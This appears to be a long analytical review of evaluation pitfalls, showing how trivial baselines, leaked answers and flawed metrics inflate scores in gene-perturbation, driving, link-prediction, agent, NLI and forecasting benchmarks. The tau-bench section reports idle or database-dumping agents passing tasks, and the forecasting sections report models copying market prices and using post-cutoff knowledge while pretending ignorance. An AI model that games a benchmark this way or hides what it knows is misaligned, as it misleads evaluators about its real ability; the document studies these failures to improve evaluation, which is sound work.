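A few months later, an overlapping team made the broader case in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. Using 14 datasets and 13 metrics, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that the poor results came largely from the metrics rather than the models. Workshop slides from EMBL (2025), where Huber works, summarise their proposal as using metrics that separate a positive control from a negative one. Such a metric should score a repeat of the experiment clearly better than a prediction made without any information about the perturbation.

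Checking whether a repeat of the experiment beats the average is a good test of a metric. If the repeat scores worse than the average, a model that does the same may still be good. But even when a metric passes this test, a model can beat the average by learning very little, because the average contains no information specific to the gene. Miller and colleagues could therefore be right that deep models capture more than the average effect, even if Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues are also right that simple linear models do as well as deep ones.

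### Six drug-response models under two metrics

In *The Metric Picks the Winner*, Bisht and Agarwal (2026) studied the related task of using a drug's chemical structure to predict how cells respond to it. They used one type of human cell and 14,026 compounds, and tested models only on compounds whose core structure was absent from the training data. They initially lacked the official weights for the contest they were entering, so they used a substitute metric that gives less weight to genes whose activity varies more. The official metric uses the weights of Mejia and colleagues. Both metrics are weighted squared errors, so lower is better.

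| Predictor | Substitute metric (rank) | Official metric (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network using chemical structure | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Neural network that also uses data on similar drugs | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average response to the most similar drugs | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Linear model using chemical properties | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Linear model using structural fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
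| Average response to all training drugs | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

On the substitute metric alone, a linear model appears to beat neural networks, and Bisht and Agarwal at first concluded that it did. On the official metric, the same model scores worst among the predictors that use any chemical information.

They overstate the change when they describe the rankings as almost reversed. The rank correlation between the two columns is about +0.2, and a complete reversal would give −1. Most of the disagreement comes from the fingerprint model, which fell from first to fifth, and the similar-drugs average, which rose from sixth to third. Both neural networks beat the overall average under either metric. The better network's error was 4% lower than the overall average's on the substitute metric and 8% lower on the official one, so the metric also affects how large the improvement looks. The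 neural networks' official scores come from two of the five test splits, so they are somewhat less certain.

### Copied predictions and false significance

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, October 2026) reports a fault in another kind of metric. Some benchmarks measure how well models predict which genes a perturbation affects. The scoring software runs a significance test for each gene, comparing the predicted cells with the control cells. But many models predict only one average profile per perturbation, so the software copies it until there are as many predicted cells as real ones. The test then treats the copies as independent evidence.

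Suppose a model predicts a value for one gene that is higher than the gene's value in 65 of 100 control cells. Tested as a single observation, the prediction is not significantly different from the controls, with a p-value of about 0.6. Testing 100 copies of the same prediction increases the test statistic by a factor of 7.6 and lowers the p-value to about 0.0001.

On six datasets, 67% of all predicted effects counted as significant. The figure was 69% for the baseline that predicts the average control cell, and therefore no effect. This is probably because most genes measure zero in most cells, so a gene's average is higher than its value in most individual cells.

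The fault matters most for precision, the share of genes on a model's list that are really affected. When Panagopoulos and colleagues lengthened the list from 50 genes to as many as 4,000, the model with the highest precision changed in 86.7% of comparisons. For their other metrics, the best model changed in at most a third of comparisons. They then compared eight predictors using only short lists, where the fault has less influence. The table shows six of these predictors. Overlap is the share of the most strongly affected genes that the prediction lists.

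| Predictor | Mean squared error | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest using gene functions | 0.127 | 0.55 | 7.2% |
| Random forest using a foundation model's gene data | 0.118 | 0.52 | 7.1% |
| Average effect | 0.124 | 0.49 | 6.7% |
| Linear model | 0.143 | 0.48 | 6.1% |
| GEARS | 0.165 | 0.45 | 6.3% |
| No change | 0.146 | 0.33 | 4.7% |

A random forest combines many decision trees. The top random forest uses the same database of gene functions as GEARS, so that information was useful even though GEARS did worse than predicting the average effect. The second uses what the foundation model scFoundation learned about genes, which suggests that pretraining helped too.

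The comparison only partly answers the reply from Miller and colleagues. Panagopoulos and colleagues used default settings and did not test scGPT or several newer models. They also calculated correlation on changes from control cells, so the score of 0.49 for predicting the average partly reflects the response shared across perturbations.

### The dispute in late 2026

The strongest recent evidence for deep learning comes from *OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, November 2026). OCCAM is a fairly simple neural network that combines cell measurements with information about gene functions and proteins. It beat the additive rule on the dataset of gene pairs that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used, with a correlation of 0.853 against 0.833 and a 16% smaller average error. The additive rule was still better at telling pairs apart.

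Bendidi and colleagues also used separate groups of control cells to calculate the predicted and true changes. If researchers subtract the same control average from both, any random error in that average enters both and makes them look more alike.

OCCAM's results were mixed when it had to predict effects in types of cell that it had not trained on. Bendidi and colleagues compared it with a transfer baseline, which reuses the same gene's measured effect from other types of cell. In human embryonic stem cells, OCCAM scored 0.644 at telling perturbations apart, compared with 0.569 for the transfer baseline and 0.5 for chance. But the transfer baseline's predictions correlated more strongly with the measured changes. Using the average control cell as the prediction, which assumes no change, gave an average error of 0.014, while the errors of OCCAM and four other deep-learning models ranged from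 0.142 to 0.200.

A model can therefore identify a perturbation and still predict its effects badly. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in simulated cells. Their model had a centroid accuracy of 0.962, close to perfect, but its error across all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for predicting the average effect.

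The dispute also depends on which perturbations a benchmark includes. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) reports that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of evaluations across nine datasets, but miss repeatable effects of other perturbations. A benchmark with more of the easily solved cases will favour the baselines. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen found that filtering the data also affects baseline scores. When the task was to predict categories, such as whether a gene's activity rises or falls, always predicting each gene's most common response was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but did far worse on the full data.

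Fixing the metric and cases in advance would stop researchers from choosing those that favour their side. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (Shoeibi and Yousefi, 2026) fixed both in advance for a related task, estimating the size of a perturbation's effect from cells already measured. Features from three foundation models clearly beat random features, but none reliably beat a simpler model of gene activity.

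A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers it an open question whether foundation models beat simple baselines and advises choosing metrics to suit the intended use. Some models now clearly do better than predicting the average effect on metrics that can detect the difference, though often not better than simple methods that use information about the gene. For embryonic stem cells, there is some reason to use OCCAM to tell the effects of different genes apart, but predicting no change currently gives better estimates of the actual activity levels.

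## Which other AI evaluations gave credit for trivial answers?

Researchers in other parts of AI have also found, as in the gene experiments, that trained models could be matched by very simple rules, such as driving straight ahead, repeating past events, doing nothing or ignoring half the question.

### Driving without looking at the road

Researchers often test self-driving systems on nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 short recorded drives, mainly in Boston and Singapore. The system gets the camera images from one moment and plans the car's path for the next three seconds. The test compares this path with the one the human driver took. Researchers call this open-loop testing, because the plan never affects what happens next. The usual scores are the average distance from the human's path and the share of planned paths that would hit a vehicle or pedestrian. Developers used these scores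 as evidence that a system could use camera images to drive well.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner with no information about the car's surroundings. Its only inputs are the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its paths were off by an average of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD-Base, a leading camera-based planner of the time. VAD-Base had fewer collisions (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference is only two or three of the 4,819 test cases.

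The command leaked a little of the answer. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "turn left" if the human driver ended up more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. The leak explains only a small part of the result, because without the command the planner's error was 0.35 metres, still slightly lower than that of VAD-Base, which had the command.

The main reason is that cars rarely do anything surprising within three seconds. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead. They removed the past positions from the blind planner, because these might also leak the answer, and added an even simpler rule of continuing straight at the current speed. They also introduced a third score, the share of planned paths that cross the edge of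 the road.

| Planner | Average distance from human's path (metres) | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Car's motion and command, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD-Base, cameras and car's motion | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and car's motion | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base without the car's motion | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
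| UniAD without the car's motion | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |

Driving straight ahead stayed closer to the human driver's path than either camera-based planner did when it had no data on the car's motion. The planner without cameras roughly matched the full systems on the first two scores but crossed the road edge more often. The cameras therefore helped in a way that the usual scores did not measure.

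Li and colleagues also gave VAD-Base blank images. It could no longer detect any objects, but its average distance from the human's path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they instead halved the speed reported to the planner, the distance rose to 3.19 metres, so VAD-Base was mostly extrapolating the car's own motion.

Giving a planner useful information can even worsen its average score, because only about 13% of the test scenes are turns. When Li and colleagues trained a simple planner of their own to recognise the road layout, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. The overall rate also rose, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have dropped the feature that made turns safer.

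The road-edge score can reward a trivial answer too. When Li and colleagues gave VAD-Base a speed of zero as input, its planned paths kept the car almost still and crossed the road edge in 1.23% of cases, less often than any planner in the table. Those paths were an average of 6.16 metres from the human driver's.

A year later, *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reported the road-edge score and added a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, where the planner's choices determine what it sees next. In that test, a car that always goes straight would leave the road at the first bend. nuScenes was still in common use in July 2026, but the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores only as supporting evidence, because they can't show whether a system recovers from its own mistakes.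 A newer open-loop test from Waymo includes a score based on human ratings. Closed-loop tests also have a weakness, because simulated traffic and images differ from real ones.

### Remembering past links

Many networks change over time, as people email each other or planes fly between airports. In a link-prediction test, a model is given two members of such a network and must predict whether they will be linked at a particular time. By 2022, the best models had nearly perfect scores on most existing benchmarks.

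In *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared five trained models with EdgeBank, a rule that predicts a link if it has occurred before and no link otherwise. In the standard test, half the links are real and half are false, made by replacing one end of a real link at random. Most of these random pairs have never been linked, so EdgeBank can reject them without using any information about timing. The researchers point out that predicting no flight between the North and South Poles this week is much less useful than predicting whether a regular commuter flight will be cancelled.

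They therefore made a harder test, in which the false links are pairs that had been linked before but were not at the time in question. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a real link above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. In each cell, the first figure is for random false links and the second for the harder ones. CAWN and TGN are two of the trained models.

| Network | EdgeBank, all past links | EdgeBank, recent links only | CAWN | TGN |
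|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | 0.91, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.84 | 0.98, 0.84 |
| Songs played on LastFM | 0.84, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.97, 0.40 | 0.73, 0.77 |
| Emails at Enron | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.87, 0.75 | 0.93, 0.51 | 0.87, 0.75 |
| Food trade between countries | 0.62, 0.54 | 0.67, 0.81 | 0.96, 0.60 | 0.68, 0.61 |

On the LastFM data, EdgeBank beat four of the five trained models in the standard test. In the harder test, the version of EdgeBank that keeps everything in memory scored roughly at chance. CAWN, the best model on most networks in the standard test, fell from 0.97 to 0.40 on LastFM. Models whose performance was more similar to EdgeBank's tended to drop more, which suggests that they also relied on memory, though five models are too few to be sure.

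But a simple rule can also do well on the harder test. On food trade, the version of EdgeBank that remembers only recent links scored 0.81, higher than all five trained models. Countries that traded last year will probably trade this year, while many of the false links are pairs that stopped trading long ago.

A similar rule worked for dated facts, such as which club a footballer played for in each year. In *History Repeats Itself*, Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024) predicted new facts from how often and how recently the same fact had been true. In one of their examples, the German football championship from 2001 to 2009, a title can count for anything from 1 point in 2001 to 9 points in 2009. Bayern Munich's five titles then total 23 of the 45 points, a score of 0.51, while Wolfsburg, the latest champion, scores 9/45 = 0.20. For a player's club, the most recent year should count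 for much more, so Gastinger and colleagues chose the weighting separately for each type of fact. For a player with no history, the rule uses how often anyone has played for each club.

Against 11 published methods, this rule ranked first or third on three of five datasets. In two datasets, more than 85% of the test facts had also been true at the previous time step.

*Base3* (2025) notes that EdgeBank has since become a widely used baseline. *HyperEvent* (2025) argues that the field needs a stronger one, because EdgeBank now trails trained models so far on several datasets that beating it proves little. *EdgeReMIND* (2026) builds an untrained rule from memory of past links and the popularity of each possible answer, then measures how much training adds. The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so a model that always ranks the right answer first scores 1. The untrained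 rule accounted for 0.902 of the final score of 0.905 on one dataset, and 0.269 of 0.270 on another. *EdgeReMIND* describes both tasks as nearly solved by memorisation, but this is true only of the first, because the final score on the second was low.

### Customer-service agents that do nothing

τ-bench (tau-bench) tests whether an AI agent can deal with an airline's or a shop's customers while following the company's rules. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up or change records in a database. The scorer compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, checks that the agent's replies contain a required piece of text.

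Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that never replies has the same effect. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such an agent passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another trivial agent, which sends the customer the entire database, passed 40% of the airline tasks.

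τ-bench also has a stricter score, which requires an agent to pass the same task several times in a row. This makes the idle agent look even better. It passes the same 38% however many repetitions the test requires, while an agent that sometimes makes mistakes loses points with each one.

The GPT-4o agent's skill relative to doing nothing is 1 − 65/62 = −0.05, but it could still have been useful. If it passed 15 of every 38 tasks that called for no change and 20 of the other 62, it would score 35% overall, yet it would have completed 20 tasks that the idle agent could not. Separate scores for the two groups would show this.

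The impossible requests belong in the benchmark because refusing them is part of the job. Without them, an agent that granted every refund might score well. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark makers to report a trivial agent's score and to choose correct end states that trivial changes can't reach. A scorer could also require the agent to tell the customer why it refused.

WebArena, which tests agents on websites, had the same problem as τ-bench. The correct answer to some of its questions is "N/A", and the language model that marks the answers accepted an empty reply.

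In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark in the same line, an AI must build the customer-service agent itself. The benchmark gives a coding agent a business's records, a client to consult and a limited budget, then scores the finished product on simulated customers that the coding agent has not seen. Using new customers makes it harder to tailor a product to the test, but would not by itself stop a product that does nothing from passing tasks where the right result is an unchanged database.

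### Sentence tests solvable from half the input

Natural language inference was a standard test for years of whether a program understands language. The program reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. In SNLI, a dataset of more than 550,000 pairs, the first sentence is a photo caption, such as one about two dogs running through a field. For each caption, paid workers wrote one sentence that was true, one that was false and one that could be either.

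SNLI rewards routine predictions, even though always choosing the most common label gets only 34.3%. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, and it got 67.0%. The best of the three full systems they tested got 86.5%.

The workers' writing habits had revealed the answers. For false sentences, they often used words such as "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For true sentences, they replaced "dog" with "animal", and for uncertain ones they added a purpose or an adjective. Some of these habits may have come from the worked example in their instructions, whose true sentence mentions animals outdoors.

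Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test into easy items, which the classifier got right from the second sentence alone, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best system scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues attribute most of the systems' success to the easy items. These supply about 72% of the best system's correct answers, partly because they make up 67% of the test. The best system must have used the first sentence too, since the classifier got every hard item wrong by definition.

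In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) gave a stronger model only the second sentence of each pair in ten datasets. It beat the most common label on six of them. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that read both sentences. It did no better than the most common label on the other four datasets, so the flaw is not inherent in the task. Poliak and colleagues also accept that some of what a model learns from the second sentences may be legitimate. A reader who knows that a statement is false of the real world may be right to doubt it before seeing any context, whereas the word "nobody" reveals only how a worker wrote the sentence.

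The test is hard to repair. If researchers delete the false sentences containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is true or uncertain. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing such clues across the labels, and they published the hard items as a separate test. *HypoNLI* (2020) later removed some training examples with patterns that hinted at the label, and separately used adversarial training to discourage models from relying on the second sentence alone.

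### Predicting machine-learning experiments

AI agents can now propose machine-learning experiments much faster than anyone can run them, so predicting which ones will work would save a lot of computing time. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether language models can make such predictions. They had language models propose and carry out 288 changes to working programs for eight past data-science competitions. Five models then read each program and its proposed change, and predicted the new score.

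The main measure was R², here the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes. Unlike the R² in the Fragile Families Challenge, it doesn't penalise predictions of the wrong size. Many of the changes had little effect, so a forecast of no change or of the average change would have been a useful baseline. Bansal and colleagues compared the models with random chance, but not with either of these forecasts.

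Their figures allow a rough estimate of the missing comparison. They fitted a line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual ones. If b is the slope of that line and the average change is close to zero, then

skill over the no-change forecast ≈ 2b − b²/R²,

with squared error as the metric. For Claude Opus 5.5, this gives 2 × 0.61 − 0.61²/0.49 = 0.46.

| Model | R² | Slope b | Direction correct | Estimated skill over no change |
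|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.08 |

The best models therefore seem to know much more than that most changes do little, while Kimi K3 hardly improves on that assumption.

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes below 1 that all the models underestimate the size of changes. But even an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would have a slope below 1, equal to its R², because it would keep its predictions close to the average when unsure. Every model's slope is higher than its R², so their predictions are, if anything, too extreme. When Opus 5.5 predicts a large improvement, the actual improvement is on average about 80% as large (0.49/0.61).

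The percentages for direction also need a baseline. Bansal and colleagues asked for half the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it, and about 57% failed to improve it. Always predicting "worse" would be right up to 57% of the time. Assuming that every change did what its proposer intended would be right about 74% of the time. The models did not see these intentions but may have inferred some from the proposals. Three of the five models did better than 74%, by two to eight percentage points. In ordinary research, every proposal is meant to help, so the proposer's intention would not be a clue.

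Another October 2026 study, *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used stronger baselines. It drew on 2,653 experiments in nine research settings, such as training a particular language model. The researchers gave the same records of past experiments to Claude Opus 5 and two simple methods: nearest neighbours, which predicts from the results of the most similar past changes, and ridge regression, a form of linear regression. The table shows how well each predictor ranked new changes, as an average rank correlation across five settings. The two columns cover different groups of settings.

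| Predictor | Records from the same setting | Records from other settings only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Both simple methods, when given records from the same setting, ranked changes better on average than Opus 5 did without records. When Opus 5 had the same records, it beat both methods in every setting, which is good evidence that it can do more than look up what similar changes usually did.

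The simple methods did much worse when their records came from other settings. In one case, nearest neighbours predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would help, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the program already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the result almost exactly, even without records. The base rate was correct for the other settings but didn't apply to this program, because they were the wrong reference class for it.

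### Four sources of easy credit

The older cases differ in why a trivial rule worked.

| Reason | Test | Rule that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The usual outcome is too common | Driving on nuScenes | Continue straight at the current speed |
| The past repeats itself | Links and dated facts | Repeat what happened before |
| Inaction is correct | τ-bench | Do nothing |
| The question gives away the answer | SNLI | Read only the second sentence |

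The categories overlap. The driving rule also relies on the past repeating itself, since it assumes the car will keep its speed. Forecasting questions can also contain clues, as when the wording of an automatically written question hints at the outcome.

Only the do-nothing agent gives the same response every time. Always choosing the same label is right about a third of the time on SNLI, and always answering "yes" is right half the time on the standard link test. Anyone who checked only the most common answer would have thought both tests were demanding.

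## What do contamination and gaming add?

The simple rules described so far can be applied without knowing any answers in advance, but they all miss surprises. Leaked answers make up for this weakness because they help most when the outcome is unusual. A system that combines a simple rule with leaked answers can appear to have foresight.

Suppose a backtest includes questions on 100 possible events, 10 of which happen. A forecaster who gives each event a 10% chance has a Brier score of 0.09, and 90% of the squared error comes from those 10 events. Now suppose a system's training text covered the 10 events, and a faint memory of them moves its forecasts halfway to the truth. The table shows how much this memory improves the Brier score with and without the base rate.

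| Forecaster | Forecast for the 90 events that don't happen | Forecast for the 10 that do | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Memory only | 50% | 75% | 0.231 |
| Base rate and memory | 10% | 55% | 0.029 |

Like a very good forecaster, the last forecaster gives low probabilities to ordinary cases and raises them only for events that happen. On questions about the future, it would have no outcomes to remember, so its score would return to about 0.09. A live test therefore removes most leakage, but 0.09 still looks much better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

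### Questions whose dates give away the answer

Live tests can take months, so researchers often use backtests instead. Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to questions from a time traveller who knows the answers. If a traveller from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because the traveller could not yet know that it was no. Similarly, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a backtest in 2025 includes the question, the answer must be no.

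One published dataset, limited to questions resolved by January 2024, includes a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be worked out from their dates. The low base rate of civil wars is misleading for a question like the one on Sudan, because every such question that resolves early resolves "yes".

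A system can exploit this only if it knows or guesses that it is in a backtest. Researchers can prevent this by keeping only questions for which they could have verified every possible answer by the test date, though that leaves fewer questions.

### Search results from the future

Many backtests let a system search the web but restrict the results to pages dated before the forecast. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. At least one page that passed the filter directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

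They describe four ways this happens, with these examples:

- **Updated pages.** A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023.
- **Related articles.** A page from 2016 had a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that none had happened.

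The order of search results can leak information too. Paleka and colleagues searched pages from before 2020 for "jan 6" and got prominent results about US politics, although the date had little political significance before the 2021 attack on the Capitol. They treat this as strong but not conclusive evidence that the search engine ranks old pages using later information.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaks affect scores by giving documents to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. Leaks therefore accounted for almost all of the improvement in this test. The average effect across all questions would be smaller, because these 93 had the worst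 leaks.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results for prediction-market questions while the questions were open, then repeated the searches after the outcomes were known. To compare the two sets of results, they had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast 60 questions from each.

| Search results | Questions whose results all but gave the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | 0.224 |
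| Serper, searched later with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, searched later with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched later with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for live results consists mostly of facts that were already public, such as a review score already above the question's threshold, and false alarms by the model that looked for leaks. Across all 144 scored questions, Gemini had a Brier score of 0.218 with Tavily's live results, worse than the market price's 0.176. A backtest using Exa's filter would have made Gemini look far better than the traders.

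### Knowledge cutoffs and instructions to forget

Blocking later web pages does not remove what a model learned in training. Researchers therefore use questions whose answers became known after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. But developers publish that date to warn users about outdated answers, and do not guarantee that the training data contains nothing more recent.

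Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, which had a cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may be leakage, or the model may have guessed, because press reports in October had discussed a possible visit. Developers' instructions to a model can also contain facts from after its cutoff. In Anthropic's chat application, the instructions for a model with a cutoff of November 2024 reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

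The model's release date is a safer limit, provided nobody updates its instructions afterwards. But it leaves less time before the test, so there are fewer questions and most are short-range.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models on 477 questions and found a 52% performance gap between models pretending not to know and models that really didn't know. A gap remained even when the model's written reasoning mentioned nothing from after the cutoff, so reading the reasoning isn't enough to rule out leakage.

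### Other people's forecasts and summaries written with hindsight

A system can also find forecasts other people have already made. Since May 2023, Manifold users have been betting on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. A model trained on their discussion could repeat their probability, and researchers might then report that it forecasts as well as people do. GPT-4.5 copied market prices on ForecastBench, so asking about the future doesn't prevent this. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast. Researchers can then give it that forecast openly.

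A subtler leak occurs when researchers prepare the evidence for the model. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) tested how much seven models improved as they read longer summaries of evidence on 40 questions. Without evidence, the models gave the correct answer an average probability of 52%. This rose to 69% when the model that wrote the summaries had access to the outcome but was told not to reveal it, and to only 57% when the writer had no access.

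An audit had found explicit leaks in only 1.67% of cases. The informed writer may have chosen facts that pointed to the right answer, even though each fact was public at the time. Jenkins and Cardei also cannot rule out that the uninformed writer produced weaker summaries. Either way, checking for forbidden facts would not have shown how much the models' apparent responsiveness depended on who wrote the summaries.

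### News questions and a classifier from 2021

Since prediction markets supply a limited number of questions, some researchers ask a language model to write more from news articles. This tends to reverse the usual bias towards "no" answers. People on prediction markets often ask about dramatic events that then don't happen, whereas journalists mostly report events that did. A journalist may write that schools in Nevada have closed, but rarely that schools in Washington have stayed open.

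Paleka and colleagues cite a question from Daily Oracle, a dataset made from news, about whether someone would find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would give this almost no chance, but the answer is yes. Knowing that the question was made from news is more useful here than knowing about crime in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they acknowledge that the estimate is subjective.

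To find out how much such clues reveal, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from each dataset and tested it on later ones. They gave it no documents, and its training data could not have included the outcomes of the later questions. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

| Questions | DeBERTa's accuracy | Chance |
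|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | up to 80% | 25% |
| Four options, written from news by a newer model with better prompts | 55% | 25% |
| Manifold, yes or no | 59% | 50% |
| Metaculus, yes or no | 55% | 50% |

Paleka and colleagues believe the classifier had learned shortcuts in the questions, like the classifier that got much of SNLI right by reading only the second sentence. Some of its success might come from legitimately learning which outcomes are common for a topic, but the test cannot separate this from the use of shortcuts. A model that got 75% of the Daily Oracle questions right would score far above chance but below a classifier that had no information about the events.

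Changing details in the questions so that some answers become "no" is a partial remedy. The questions are still oddly specific, and some subjects are still missing. For example, if a company closes in early 2025, few articles will discuss its revenue later that year, so a question writer is unlikely to ask about it. But the question would have been reasonable to ask a forecaster in 2024, and the answer would have been zero.

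Questions taken from prediction markets can have a very different base rate from questions written for a benchmark. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a set of 300 Polymarket questions, of which 22% had "yes" answers, and a set of 232 questions written by AI agents, of which 63% did. The AI-written questions came largely from event calendars and scheduled data releases, so the choice of events and thresholds can also raise the share of "yes" answers.

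On the Brier Index, where higher is better, a constant forecast of each set's own base rate scores 58.4 on the first set and 51.7 on the second. Three models without search scored 59.1 to 61.3 on the first set, and three others scored 49.2 to 54.1 on the second. The best model in each group beat the constant forecast by a similar margin, 2.9 points on the first set and 2.4 on the second, so most of the difference between the groups comes from the questions.

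### Measuring leakage and adjusting scores

The usual check for leakage through training compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (August 2026), Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can fail in both directions. They tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd. A model's knowledge becomes outdated, so it does better on events close to its cutoff even without leakage.

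Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is uncontaminated either, because leakage can cancel out a difference in difficulty or knowledge. HouseholdBench's unchanged scores after the cutoff are therefore reassuring but not conclusive.

The difficulty is that researchers observe only one number for each set of questions:

observed error = honest error − gain from leakage.

A Brier score of 0.10 could come from an honest error of 0.10 with no leakage, or from an honest error of 0.18 that leakage lowered by 0.08. Asking more questions of the same kind does not show which is true. Zhang and Stadie propose two outside references that can separate honest error from the gain due to leakage, if certain assumptions hold.

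One way to measure leakage is to compare a model's error just before and just after its training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, but memory of outcomes stops when the training data ends, so a sudden rise in error at the cutoff suggests leakage. The comparison measures leakage only near that date.

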